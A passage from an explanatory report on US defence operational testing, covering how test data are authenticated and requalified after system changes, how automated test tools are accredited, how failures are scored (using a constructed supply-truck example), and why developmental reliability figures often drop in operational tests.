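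How the panel should treat the reading depends on its cause. If the engine overheated, the reading stays because it is evidence about the truck, and a later meeting will decide whether the incident counts as a failure. If the sensor broke, the panel should mark the reading as invalid and record its reasons. If the data were converted incorrectly, someone only needs to process the raw file again. The panel should not blame the sensor just because an overheated engine would be embarrassing, so it should look for independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a driver's note about steam.

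The group's final output is an authenticated database. DoDI 5000.98 requires testers to mark authenticated data clearly, keep them apart from unmarked data, and leave them unchanged. Marking and separation prevent analysts from mixing checked figures with preliminary ones. Leaving the data unchanged means the test agency and DOT&E, which must each do their own analysis, start from the same numbers. If someone later finds an error, the safest remedy is to add a new, dated version with an explanation and keep the old one. A digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, makes unrecorded changes easy to detect.

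When the group authenticates data, it confirms only that they faithfully represent what happened in the environment the testers used, so an accurate record of an easy test can pass. The agency decides separately whether the data are good enough for an operational evaluation, using the criteria in its test concept.

### From 12,500 miles to 10,000

In the hypothetical run, the panel checks the configuration entries against the factory's build records and notices that truck T5, the one the company added, has a transmission with a part number ending in B. The part numbers on the other four trucks end in C. The manufacturer replaced version B after finding that its clutch plates wore out early, and every production truck will have version C.

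Truck T5 covered 2,500 miles, and the soldiers recorded its faults correctly, so the panel authenticates all 12,500 miles. But the agency had agreed beforehand that only production-representative trucks would count towards reliability, and T5 is not one. The agency therefore subtracts T5's 2,500 miles and accepts the remaining 10,000 as qualified data.

T5's failures and miles have to be kept or discarded together. If the company discarded the failures as irrelevant but kept the miles, it would divide 12,500 miles by the failures from only 10,000. That would inflate the average distance between failures by 25 per cent, whatever the number of failures. A truck that really averaged 850 miles between mission failures would appear to average about 1,060 and so pass its 1,000-mile requirement.

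The company could object that the agency is throwing away useful evidence, because T5's axles, brakes and starter motor were identical to the other trucks'. This is partly right, since T5 can still alert engineers to a weak starter motor. But counting its miles for the rest of the truck is harder to justify, because a transmission affects the load on the driveshaft and how often the driver has to brake.

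The gap in T2's recording needs to be handled differently. The recorder was off for 60 miles, but the odometer gives the distance and the soldiers' log covers the breakdowns and repairs, so those miles can count towards reliability. The analyst working on fuel range has to leave them out because that analysis needs the recorder's speed and idling times.

A panel can find many defects by comparing records that ought to agree. These are some that could occur in the truck's data.

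| Defect | Sign (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| Missing trips | The store issued fuel for 2,900 miles, but the log shows 2,500 |
| Duplicate records | Two trips start in the same second and cover the same distance |
| Wrong clock | Mechanics begin a repair before the truck breaks down |
| Mixed units | One truck's distance is 1.6 times the others' on the same route |
| Failed sensor | The oil pressure stays exactly the same all day |
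| Unrecorded repair | A part's serial number changes with no entry in the repair log |
| Confused identifiers | One driver is at the wheel of two trucks at once |
| Excessive cleaning | No truck ever stops for less than five minutes |
| Entries written from memory | Every repair takes a multiple of 30 minutes |

Most of these have innocent explanations. The fuel discrepancy might come from a leaking tank or a long period of idling, and the panel has to rule those out before it concludes that the company omitted 400 miles.

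### When the system changes afterwards

T5's transmission was out of date before the run began. The problem is more awkward if the manufacturer changes the truck after the agency has accepted the data. DoDI 5000.98 then requires a review that covers qualified data the changes may have "inadvertently affected". Such effects are easier to miss because engineers usually know only what they meant to change. Suppose new engine software improves the truck's fuel consumption but makes the engine run hotter. The old fuel figures are obviously obsolete, but much of the evidence about hoses, seals and the cooling system is also obsolete, which is less obvious.

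The authenticated database stays the same, since the trucks did drive those miles. Only the status of the data changes, and perhaps only for some measures. New engine software, for example, would not affect the payload figure.

Instead of repeating the whole run, testers can use regression testing, which checks whether a modification has caused or exposed defects in parts of the system that nobody meant to change. This works well for faults that appear immediately, but much less well for changes in reliability. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a truck averaging 1,000 miles between failures has an 82 per cent chance of completing a 200-mile check without one. If the new software had halved that average to 500 miles, the chance would still be 67 per cent, so a clean run would hardly help the evaluator tell whether reliability had fallen.

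The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (DoDM 5000.96, 2024) assigns regression testing according to who owns the software factory, the set of tools and environments that produces the software. If the contractor owns it, the manual calls for the contractor to run the regression tests, with operational testers in support. The evidence for keeping old contractor data may then be new contractor data, which also need a pedigree.

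Frequent releases make requalification the hardest of the evaluator's conditions to keep. The contractor can satisfy the others once, during the test, and they stay satisfied. Data can lose their qualification months later through a change that has nothing to do with the test. Programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and the Department encourages more frequent deliveries. Suppose a programme releases software every week, as Kessel Run did, and each release has only a 2 per cent chance of altering a particular test result. The chance that the result survives a year of releases is 0.98⁵², or about 35 per cent. (The same difficulty arises with AI models that their developers keep updating.)

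Pentagon rules give evaluators some help keeping up. The Department of Defense manual requires contractors' software factories to send test results to a shared repository in near real time, and it requires operational test agencies to collect configuration and defect records. DoDI 5000.98 also directs the agencies to watch the testing of every software increment, including those that will never reach users, and determine which data they can use. But the agencies do this only "as resources allow", so a short-staffed agency may learn about a relevant change after it has relied on the old result.

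DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a memorandum no longer in force, set out a practical approach to testing frequent upgrades. At each delivery, the test agency assessed the risk from the changes, taking into account earlier results, known vulnerabilities and developmental data, and then proposed a suitable amount of testing to DOT&E. A corrected spelling mistake on a screen might need almost no testing, while a new login system would need a good deal.

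Data can also go out of date even when the system hasn't changed. Under DoDI 5000.98, the programme manager must work with the testers to set triggers for re-evaluating a system in service, such as the passage of time or a new mission. If the Army sent the hypothetical trucks to a desert, evaluators would need to re-examine the results of the spring run, in which the temperature never exceeded 19 °C.

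### Accrediting automated test tools

Weekly releases come too often to test by hand, so programmes automate their tests. DoDM 5000.96 requires as much automation as possible in integrated and operational testing. Automated checks are consistent, which is an advantage when they are correct, but a faulty check can report the same false pass thousands of times.

The Department of Defense requires operational test agencies and live-fire organisations to independently verify, validate and accredit any automated test capability that provides data for an operational evaluation. Verification means checking that a tool works as its designers specified, and validation means checking that its results match reality. Accreditation is an official decision that the results are acceptable for a particular use. The Department's glossary defines accreditation only for simulations, but the idea is easy to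 apply to automated test tools.

Suppose the hypothetical truck comes with software that mechanics use to order spare parts. The contractor's automated test presses the order button and reports a pass when the word "submitted" appears on the screen. The tool would pass verification because it does look for that word, but it might fail validation because the depot may never have received the order. The agency could check whether orders arrive by placing some itself and telephoning the depot. It could also plant ten known faults in a copy of the software and count how many the tool detects.

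Because the agency must be independent, it can't rely on the contractor's certificate alone. It needs access to the tool and people who understand it. On paper, DoDM 5000.96 covers both. The programme manager must give testers access to the contractor's test tools, automated scripts and software pipelines, and the test working group must include people who can design automated scripts. The agency should also recheck a tool whenever someone modifies it, for the same reason that it reviews old data after a change to the truck.

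### The rule on old penetration tests

DOT&E's rule on reusing another organisation's penetration test dates from a two-page memorandum, *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010). Some programmes had misread the office's 2009 guidance to mean that cybersecurity testing had to take place during the initial operational test. In the memorandum, Michael Gilmore corrected this misreading, encouraged earlier testing, if possible in an integrated event, and allowed the reuse of penetration tests less than a year old.

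Evaluators had to know enough about the old test to judge it, which was in effect a condition on the data's pedigree. The 2014 memorandum indicates what information they needed, although DOT&E wrote it later and for new tests. For each attempted intrusion, DOT&E wanted the technique, the tools, the starting point, the time taken, the outcome and the level of difficulty. "Low" difficulty meant that an attacker without formal training could do it, and "high" meant that it took the resources of a nation state. The starting point matters because a team that failed to break in from outside may have learned little about what an attacker could do with a mechanic's stolen laptop.

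Testers also had to record their use of "white cards", which are simulated events. If the team couldn't break in, or the system was too fragile for a real attack, the testers could announce a simulated intrusion to see how the defenders reacted. Without that record, anyone reusing the results could mistake a simulated intrusion for a real one.

The one-year rule does not appear in DoDM 5000.96, a Department of Defense manual that absorbs and cancels a different DOT&E memorandum from September 2010, on information and business systems. The rule had probably lapsed ten years earlier, because the 2014 memorandum listed the 2010 correction among the guidance it superseded. The 2014 procedures divided cybersecurity testing into a cooperative search for weaknesses and a simulated attack. Testers could combine the search with developmental testing if the environment was realistic and DOT&E approved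 in advance. They could also use data from earlier operational tests, including tests of related systems. DOT&E had to approve any use of development data to settle operational questions. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018), which has the same title as the 2014 memorandum, replaced those procedures in April 2018.

An evaluator in 2026 therefore shouldn't cite the 2010 rule to justify accepting an old penetration test. The general conditions in DoDI 5000.98 still apply, and DoDM 5000.96 refers testers to DoDM 5000.99 for testing survivability, which includes resistance to cyberattack. A one-year limit would in any case be too long for some software. If a programme releases a new version every week, an eleven-month-old penetration test predates nearly fifty versions.

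## Deciding what counts as a failure

Once a panel has authenticated the data, evaluators can rely on the log's record that a truck stopped at a certain mile and that a mechanic worked on it for three hours. They still have to decide whether to score the stop as a failure. Because operational tests are short and produce few failures, that decision can easily double a reliability figure.

Suppose the Army's test agency runs a 2,000-mile operational test of the supply truck, with soldiers driving and making the repairs. The log contains seven incidents. The agency and the programme office agree on what happened in all seven, but they score two of them differently.

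| Incident (constructed example) | Test agency | Programme office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A coolant hose split, and another truck towed this one back | Mission failure | Mission failure |
| 2. The starter motor failed at the depot, and the load stayed behind | Mission failure | Mission failure |
| 3. A soldier without the factory tool cracked the housing while changing a fuel filter, and the truck missed its run | Mission failure | Operator error |
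| 4. A driver left the transmission in low range at night; it overheated, a seal burst and the truck stopped | Mission failure | Operator error |
| 5. A mirror bracket broke; the driver taped it up and delivered the load | Minor fault | Minor fault |
| 6. Mechanics changed the oil at the planned interval | Scheduled maintenance | Scheduled maintenance |
| 7. The test team's data recorder drained the battery | No test | No test |

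The agency counts four mission failures, which gives an average of 500 miles between failures, half of what the Army requires. The programme office counts two, which gives 1,000 miles and exactly meets the requirement. Neither side has hidden or invented anything. For the truck to meet the requirement, the programme office has to win both arguments, because three failures would give an average of only 667 miles.

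### Failure definitions

To limit such arguments, programmes write down what counts as a failure and how to classify incidents. The Army's *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, an appendix to an equipment specification, is a typical example. It sorts incidents into no-test events, scheduled and unscheduled maintenance, system failures and tactical mission failures. A system failure is an actual or imminent malfunction that needs a repair the crew can't put off. Mission failures need a separate category because a system failure doesn't always stop the mission. For example, a crew might replace a split hose at the roadside and still deliver on time.

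"No test" means that the incident was unrelated to how the hardware performed. The appendix lists accidents, abuse, unrealistic conditions and the limits of the test site. It also lists improper operation and maintenance, which is the basis for the programme office's argument about the hypothetical truck. The soldier used the wrong tool on the filter and the driver chose the wrong range, so both incidents could count as no test under these criteria. Evaluators of AI models face a similar question when a task fails because the test software broke.

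Leaving out such mistakes makes sense for an engineer who wants to know which parts to redesign. But an operational evaluator has to judge whether a transport company can keep its trucks running, and suitability includes training, manuals and supply. If ordinary soldiers will keep making the same mistake, the evaluator needs to count it.

The appendix leaves some incidents to judgement because hard rules can't cover them all. It also allows scores to change later. The scoring conference, the meeting that classifies the incidents, can remove a failure from an adjusted figure if it agrees that a modification would have prevented that failure. The adjusted figure helps engineers estimate how reliable the improved version will be, but it is partly a forecast, so an evaluator who receives only that figure should ask for the original scores.

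### From incident report to score

Scoring starts with a report on each incident. The 2006 U.S. Army regulation calls this a test incident and corrective action report. For the hypothetical truck, a useful report would give the mileage, what the crew was doing, what they noticed, what the mechanics repaired and how long the truck was out of action. Engineers then work out what broke and why. At the scoring conference, participants compare each report with the criteria and classify the incident by consensus or vote.

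James Streilein, later the executive director of the Army Test and Evaluation Command, attended these meetings as a reliability analyst. In *Interview with Dr. James J. Streilein* (Barton, 2023), he recalls that the contractor and the programme manager would blame any reliability failure on the testers or the soldiers. If the others didn't agree, the contractor would argue that the Army's requirements had not properly described the conditions of use. At a separate review meeting, a contractor's engineer objected to Streilein's low reliability estimate, saying the company would fix all the failures, and Streilein was told he would be sued if he persisted.

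Streilein was on the other side of these arguments and was recalling them decades later, so "any failure" may be an exaggeration. But people whose programme depends on the failure count have a reason to dispute every incident, and a vote would let them help decide which ones count.

The Navy's current procedure uses a scoring board and doesn't involve a vote. The *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test agency, says the board's chair comes from the agency. The board first decides whether the data qualify for operational use, checking, for example, that the system was in the right configuration and that trained, representative operators used it. It then scores the results where necessary, for example as a hit or a miss, or by whether there was a mission failure.

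Outside organisations may attend and are encouraged to speak frankly. If the test team and the headquarters staff can't agree, the chair writes a summary of their differences, confirms that both sides accept the summary and moves on. Senior agency officials settle the matter later. The handbook rejects "forced consensus", and a chair who feels that anyone is compromising the agency's procedures must stop the meeting. Recording the disagreement is better than voting because later readers can see what the argument was about, not just who won.

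The equivalent elsewhere is likely to have a different name. Edwards Air Force Base has a Joint Reliability and Maintainability Review Board, and OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025) provides for a separate scoring board for cyber test data. For Army evaluators, the June 2018 edition of the U.S. Army test regulation is a better starting point than the 2006 edition.

### The memorandum of October 2012

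On 5 October 2012 Gilmore sent the services' test executives and the heads of the test agencies a DOT&E memorandum titled *Independent Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Suitability Assessments*. He reported that "in some instances" agencies were treating other organisations' failure definitions and scoring criteria as mandatory, letting outsiders vote on the scoring of failures during operational tests, or both. Inside Defense pointed out that he didn't name the programmes. He also didn't say how many there were, so the memorandum is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

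Inside Defense took the outsiders to include people with allegiance to the office developing the weapon. Gilmore's only example was the capability managers, who attend the developer's meetings to represent a system's users and the doctrine for using it. His rule therefore denied a vote to the representatives of the soldiers who would use the equipment, as well as to the manufacturer, which section 4171 already barred from setting evaluation criteria on major programmes. The only reason Gilmore gave was the need for independence. Another may be that people who have spent years asking for a system don't want to see it fail.

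From then on, the agencies had to judge suitability "based solely on their own independent scoring of reliability failures". They could consult outside criteria as "guidance only". Every operational test plan they submitted to DOT&E for approval had to acknowledge this rule explicitly. Gilmore thought this was important because a system that misses its reliability requirement is typically rated "not suitable". In the constructed case, a vote on two incidents could therefore change the truck's suitability rating.

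DoDI 5000.98 still requires the agency to do its own analysis, and letting a programme office vote on the scores would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Gilmore still allowed developers, user representatives and developmental testers to take part in the initial review of failure reports to clarify what had happened. For the hypothetical truck, the transmission's manufacturer could explain at what temperature the seal bursts, and the programme office could produce the drivers' training records. The agency would then decide how those facts affected the score.

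Under the handbook of OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test agency, testers send the programme manager the raw data and report each performance problem as they find it. If a senior officer agrees, they also share draft descriptions of the problems. The programme manager can suggest causes and point to further data but can't edit the drafts. The programme manager can also comment on draft conclusions after the agency's reviewers have approved them and before its commander makes the final decision.

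The rules for contractors are stricter. Support contractors may give their views at a scoring board but may not speak for the government. Only participants from the test agency and DOT&E see personal information from crew surveys and interviews. This restriction may make it easier for a sailor to admit a mistake.

### The case for letting developers score

The people who designed a system usually know best how it fails. Where a soldier sees smoke, the transmission's designer can tell whether a seal failed from heat or because someone had fitted it badly. The cause can change the score. If the test team had damaged the hypothetical truck's seal while installing a temperature probe, incident 4 would be scored as "no test", and the designer might be the only person able to recognise the damage.

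Developers also have a good argument for common criteria, because engineers need to count failures consistently to track reliability from one test to the next. If the truck's maker left out operator errors in its endurance run and the Army then counted them in the operational test, the truck would seem to have become less reliable even though only the definition had changed. The Department of the Navy (2023), in its reliability guidebook, lists failure definitions and scoring criteria among the engineering activities that improve a design during development, and it wants reliability work fully integrated with testing.

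Designers can explain the damage to a seal without having a vote on the score, and evaluators should check the explanation. Streilein told Barton that contractors and programme managers commonly claimed to understand why every failure happened and to have an improvement ready for the next test or for fielding. In his experience, these claims often turned out to be untrue.

Evaluators can also make test phases comparable without giving up control of the criteria by scoring each log twice, once under the developer's definition of failure and once under their own. They need a description of every incident to do this, which is another reason to require raw records in the contract. OPTEVFOR's *Operational Test and Evaluation Manual* (2021) commits the Navy's agency to using all qualified data, whatever their source, so the agency may have to rescore a contractor's log anyway. Gilmore's memorandum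 does not prevent an agency from adopting the developer's criteria where it agrees with them.

An independent agency that scores alone can be too harsh or wrong, and nobody can outvote it. The programme office's best protection is to have the agency write down a reason for every score and publish any objection from the office next to it.

### Settling the truck dispute

A mission failure is a fault that stops the hypothetical truck from completing its task, so the evaluator should start with that task, which is to get ammunition to the brigade before dawn with the company's own drivers, mechanics, tools and spare parts. DOT&E's *Reporting of OTE Results* (2010) likewise judges a system by its use in combat "by a typical military crew or unit".

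In incident 3, the ammunition didn't arrive. No transport company has the factory tool, so any of them would have the same problem. The agency is therefore right to count the incident as a mission failure.

Incident 4 is harder to decide. Suppose the driver had completed the standard training, but the range switch sits next to an identical switch and the two are hard to tell apart in the dark. Under OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), the Navy treats a system that is cumbersome and slows its users down as a problem of effectiveness, and one that is delicate and easily broken as a problem of suitability. The truck broke after a mistake that a trained driver could easily make at night, so this incident counts against its reliability too. If the wrong range had only slowed the truck down, the agency could have left the incident out of the failure count but would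 still have had to report the problem under effectiveness.

The programme office could change the agency's mind with new facts. For example, the agency would probably classify incident 4 as "no test" if the driver had missed a course that every driver in the field will take, or had been racing another truck. Without such facts, the agency will still count all four mission failures.

The agency's report should still give both figures. It might state that the truck had four mission failures in 2,000 miles, an average of 500 miles between failures, and did not meet its requirement of 1,000. It would add that the programme office attributes incidents 3 and 4 to operator error, and that the average without them would be 1,000 miles. The first figure is the agency's finding. The second shows roughly how much a better filter housing and a different switch might improve reliability, and lets readers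 who disagree with the agency see how much the disagreement affects the result.

The same scores affect other measures. OPTEVFOR describes mission failures as the link between reliability, ease of repair, logistic support and availability (the share of time a system is ready for use). If the company waited two days for a new filter housing, dropping incident 3 as operator error could also remove those two days from the truck's downtime.

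The evaluator should also translate the averages into the number of failures a commander can expect. If a company's forty trucks each drive 100 miles in a night, they cover 4,000 miles in total. With an average of 500 miles between mission failures, the company can expect about eight trucks to fail, compared with four at 1,000 miles. Whether the brigade can manage without eight loads of ammunition matters more than the average. In his 2010 memorandum on reporting, Gilmore warned against judging a system on performance parameters alone, partly because a system can miss some of them and still help a unit do its mission better.

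Even after the evaluators settle which incidents count as failures, 2,000 miles is a short test. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a truck that truly averages 1,000 miles between failures would still have four or more during the test about 14 per cent of the time, while one that averages only 500 would have two or fewer about 24 per cent of the time. The programme office's figure of 1,000 miles would therefore be weak evidence that the truck meets its requirement, even if the agency accepted both of the office's objections.

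The programme office may buy every transport company the missing tool and ask the agency to remove incident 3. The agency should refuse to change the original score, because the soldiers in the test didn't have the tool. It can check the correction separately. The Navy has a procedure for verifying corrected faults, but OPTEVFOR does not allow that check to raise an unsatisfactory rating to satisfactory for programmes on DOT&E's oversight list. Under such a rule, the truck would need further operational testing to earn a better rating.

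## How well developmental results have held up in operational tests

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical truck reported an average of 1,100 miles between mission failures in its endurance run, and the Army's test agency then measured 500 in the operational test. Both figures could be accurate. An evaluator who wants to use the contractor's test miles needs to know why the figures differ and whether a drop that large is unusual.

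### The same systems in both tests

The most direct evidence is a comparison of developmental and operational test results for 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004. It appears in *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council panel's study of why so many weapons miss their reliability requirements. For each system, the two tests took place fairly close together and used the same measure, some version of the mean time between failures. The panel concluded that reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests.

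It is harder to say how much lower operational reliability was. The panel charted the ratio of developmental to operational reliability for each system, but its text gives no average, and the data came from an unpublished presentation by Ernest Seglie. An evaluator therefore can't use the report to apply a standard discount to a contractor's figure. The sample also comes from a single service and is more than twenty years old. Choosing tests that were close together in time made the comparison fairer, because the designs had less time to change, but it may have excluded programmes that spent years correcting faults between developmental and operational testing.

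Luck could explain part of the drop. Programmes tend to enter the operational test when their developmental results look good enough, so some enter after an unusually good run. Suppose a truck really averages 800 miles between mission failures, and the programme sends it to the operational test if it has no more than four failures in 4,000 developmental miles. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the truck will pass about 44 per cent of the time. In the runs it passes, it will average about three failures, an apparent rate of more than 1,300 miles between failures. A second 4,000-mile test under identical conditions would average five failures, so the truck's reliability would seem to have fallen by 40 per cent even though the truck had not changed.

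Luck can't explain everything in the panel's sample, since some programmes went ahead after missing their requirement in the developmental test. But luck is still a reason to distrust a single good test run, even one conducted honestly.

### How many systems meet their requirements

Far more figures exist on whether systems meet their reliability requirements in operational tests than on the gap between developmental and operational results. The pass rates show how often systems miss their requirements, but they don't measure that gap, because a system can miss its requirement in both kinds of test, or lose half its reliability between them and still pass.

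The table draws on the National Research Council panel, DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report*, and *Test and Evaluation for Reliability*, an article by Freeman and Dickinson, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

| Sample | Met the reliability requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tests of the largest programmes, 1985–1990 | 41% | National Research Council |
| Operational tests of the largest programmes, 1996–2000 | 20% | National Research Council |
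| Operational tests of the largest Army systems, 1997–2006 | About a third | National Research Council |
| Evaluations sent to Congress, 2006–2011 | Half of 52 | National Research Council |
| Initial operational tests, fiscal years 1997–2012 | 67 of 118 (57%) | DOT&E |
| Systems under Pentagon oversight, 2015 assessment | About 50% | Freeman and Dickinson |

The samples overlap and cover different kinds of programme, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The panel also reported that only 30 per cent of 170 systems overseen by DOT&E since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their reliability requirements, a much better figure that it didn't reconcile with the others. "About half" is a fair but imprecise summary for the years after 1997.

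Reforms in the mid-1990s plausibly explain the low point later that decade. Frank Kendall, then the acting acquisition chief, told the panel's workshop that the problem had become very serious after these reforms. They eliminated sets of military standards, ended much of the Pentagon's central oversight of engineering and developmental testing, and brought severe staff cuts. The Defense Science Board similarly found in 2008 that over the previous 15 years programmes had largely stopped using reliability growth methods, in which engineers repeatedly test a system, correct what fails and track whether the failures become rarer.

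The Pentagon rarely cancels a programme for missing its reliability requirement. Of the 52 systems in the 2006–2011 sample, half missed their reliability threshold, but DOT&E judged only 30 per cent unsuitable, and the Pentagon cancelled none. At least ten systems must therefore have missed the threshold without being rated unsuitable, so a miss leads to that rating less automatically than Michael Gilmore's 2012 memorandum on scoring implied. Programmes often pay for poor reliability later. After seven years of F-22A production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and help the fighter reach its baseline reliability.

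More recent figures cover suitability as a whole, not just reliability. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E rated 3 of 13 systems (23 per cent) operationally suitable in fiscal year 2025, compared with 77 of 159 (48 per cent) over the previous nine years. Thirteen systems is a small sample, and if the earlier rate still applied, three or fewer would be rated suitable by chance about 6 per cent of the time. DOT&E also shortened its oversight list during the year, which may have changed the mix of programmes.

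### Why reliability falls

The National Research Council panel attributed the gap between developmental and operational results to developmental tests that use highly trained operators, leave out the enemy, follow a script and simulate some of the system's functions. Differences in scoring and in the design itself can widen it. Integrated testing can remove some of these causes more easily than others.

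Gentle test conditions are among the easiest problems to correct. Paul Ellner, a reliability specialist at the Army's systems analysis agency, gave the panel's workshop an example in which only 10 per cent of test drives were on rough ground, compared with 80 per cent of the expected missions. Suppose a truck has a mission failure every 250 miles on rough tracks and every 1,500 miles on good roads. It averages 1,000 miles between failures and meets its requirement if 10 per cent of its distance is on rough tracks, but averages only 300 miles if 80 per cent is.

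Ellner's remedy is "balanced" testing, which matches the stress that builds up in each hour of testing to that of the real mission. Operational testers who join the planning early can ask for roads and loads that match the mission, but they will find it harder to reproduce the effects of an enemy. The panel suggested simulating some of the strains an enemy would cause, such as those of sudden evasive manoeuvres.

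Expert operators are a separate problem because they can make even a rough track easier on the vehicle. They know how the system should sound and when to stop, and in a scripted test they often know what will happen next. The panel saw little reason for operators to know the exact sequence of events, so testers could often easily hide it from them. Replacing expert operators with ordinary units is harder because those units are hard to schedule. For software, the panel proposed lending early versions to units, which would report the problems they found.

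Factory mechanics give the system a similar advantage because they fix small faults that an ordinary unit would miss. Integrated testing removes this advantage only if the contractor lets soldiers do the repairs and accepts that its own test will probably take longer.

Design changes can make a system more or less reliable in operational tests than it was in developmental ones. Early prototypes usually break down more often than the finished product, so developmental tests tend to understate its reliability. But late changes can introduce new faults, especially where parts of the system connect. Programmes may also enter the operational test with repairs that exist only on paper. The panel wanted the Pentagon to stop accepting paper studies of repairs on their own and to require tests of the whole system with the repairs in place. Designs still change under integrated testing, but it can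 shorten the time between a change and the next realistic test.

Different scoring rules can create a gap between developmental and operational results even when nothing physical has changed, as in the dispute over the constructed truck's seven incidents. Freeman and Dickinson list missing or disputed scoring procedures among the reasons programmes have poor reliability. Integration can remove this cause almost entirely if the contractor records every incident and the agency rescores the log.

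The most persistent failures appear only when people use the complete system for a whole mission. The panel thought this might be why interface problems often surface first in operational tests, after developmental tests in which simulations stood in for some functions. In its report for fiscal year 2008, DOT&E complained that developmental tests of software too often resembled feasibility demonstrations, which showed that a product could work under one set of circumstances. Military networks had satellite links, extensive encryption and users with little bandwidth, but some developers had assumed that software would behave on them as it did on the World Wide Web.

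Testing each step of a process separately can miss problems that appear only when the steps are tested together. In fiscal year 2023, the Pentagon's Joint Interoperability Test Command tested RevX, the billing system in the military's electronic health record. According to DOT&E, which observed the test, staff could register patients, most clinics could document care, and coders could assign billing codes. But front-desk staff didn't collect some of the personal and insurance details needed for a bill, so other staff had to correct the claims by hand. DOT&E rated RevX partially effective for the basic tasks and not effective for billing from start to finish.

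Integrated testing can expose such faults early only if the other systems and a trained unit are available, which they often aren't until late in development. Making the system more reliable on the test track doesn't help with these faults. Ellner pointed out that even a perfect score in a developmental test may mean little if the test can't produce the failures that occur in use. Suppose faults that never appear on the track stop the hypothetical truck once every 900 miles in the field. Even if the manufacturer eliminated every failure on the track, the truck would still miss its 1,000-mile requirement.

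Realistic testing does not fix poor design. DOT&E examined the 51 programmes that had missed their reliability thresholds between 1997 and 2012 and found that inadequate design margins and poor management accounted for 76 per cent of the root causes. A design margin is the extra strength that lets a part survive more stress than its designers expect. A rough test can expose a thin margin that a gentle test might miss, but engineers still need time and money to widen it.

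Software accounted for another 12 per cent. The APG-79 fighter radar, for example, kept hanging for no apparent reason, and coding errors caused 19 critical failures in a system that protects large aircraft from heat-seeking missiles.

### A turret that rarely failed until the vehicle moved

Ellner also described a real vehicle, which he didn't name, whose turret had seemed fairly reliable in developmental testing, where it accounted for 8 per cent of the vehicle's failure rate. In that testing, contractor technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew electricity from the base's supply. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicles and ran the turrets on the vehicles' own power, and the turret's share rose to 60.4 per cent.

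These are shares of all failures, so estimating how much more often the turret failed requires an assumption about the rest of the vehicle. If the rest failed equally often in both tests, the turret failed about 17.5 times as often in the operational test, and the vehicle as a whole about 2.3 times as often. If driving also caused more failures in the rest of the vehicle, as seems likely, both increases were larger.

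When analysts adjusted the developmental data to match the expected pattern of use, the turret's share rose from 8 to 23.9 per cent, which was a better forecast but still far too low. Such an adjustment can give more weight to failures that testers have seen, but it can't add the effects of movement and vehicle power to a test that had neither. More elaborate models, such as the one in *Methodology for Assessing Reliability Growth Using Multiple Information Sources* (Wayne, 2013), allow for a difference between developmental and operational environments, but analysts still need evidence of how large that difference is.

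An evaluator could have spotted the problem from the test conditions alone. The developmental data were poor evidence of how often the turret would fail in the field, though they might still have been useful for measuring wear on a stationary turret. An integrated event with soldiers, a moving vehicle and its own generator could have revealed the problem earlier.

### F-35 flights that counted for some purposes

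The F-35 program is an example of evaluators using early data without accepting them for the final evaluation. A joint team of American, British and Australian operational testers began flying software version 30R08 in 2022. DOT&E approved their plan in stages between February 2023 and August 2025, and the plan allowed some events to use unfinished software, according to its March 2026 report.

The testers could use F-35s with immature software in small, tightly controlled flights to measure new capabilities and check corrections, and in large joint exercises to see how well the F-35 worked with other aircraft. To fully evaluate the aircraft's lethality and survivability, they needed dedicated missions, generally with the final software.

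In February 2024 the team stopped operational testing of 30R08 because of critical deficiencies and unstable software. The team resumed limited testing in October and completed a test with a guided bomb. During fiscal year 2025 the testers mainly helped the developers, and they wrote 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned capabilities that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing.

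The contractor planned three iterations of the software but needed at least thirteen. The programme intended to release it to the field in March 2023 but still hadn't by the end of September 2025. Dedicated testing began that month in a large exercise.

DOT&E used the early flights to describe problems with the 30R08 software but concluded that it couldn't assess the software's effectiveness because testing had been inadequate. It applied a similar restriction to simulation. Developers had begun adding the new software to a flight simulator that had supported the F-35's initial operational test. They planned to finish validating the updated simulator in time for formal accreditation in early fiscal year 2027, and operational testers couldn't use it for their trials until then.

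DOT&E was stricter with the F-35 than with the developmental firings on the Self-Defense Test Ship. The difference is easy to justify because the F-35's software was still changing and the smaller flights didn't represent whole missions.

Evaluators often have doubts about the evidence even at the end of testing. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E found the testing fully adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. The limitations it reported included developmental testing that lacked operational context.

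### What operational tests miss

Operational results can also make a system look better than it is. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance information system can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all. DOT&E therefore warned that the reliability figures don't accurately reflect how unstable the mission systems are. An evaluator who compared those figures with a developmental log that captured every reset could wrongly conclude that the aircraft had become more reliable in service.

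Operational tests are also too short to reveal much about wear and ageing. The National Research Council panel therefore wanted the Pentagon to keep tracking reliability after fielding, partly to find problems that both developmental and operational tests had missed.

Good systems can also fail short tests. Freeman and Dickinson calculated how long a test must be to demonstrate a requirement with 80 per cent confidence. If the hypothetical truck were built to average 2,000 miles between mission failures, twice its requirement, it would have an 87 per cent chance of passing a 10,000-mile test. A truck built to average 1,500 miles would need a test of about 20,000 miles for a similar chance.

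### A chemical detector that left the list

The Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, a portable device that warns troops of chemical weapons, completed a multi-service operational test in August 2024 under a DOT&E-approved plan. The programme office and the manufacturer worked to improve detection and reduce false alarms, added a heat sink to prevent overheating, and upgraded the hardware to withstand electromagnetic interference. They also revised the cleaning tools, maintenance checks and manual.

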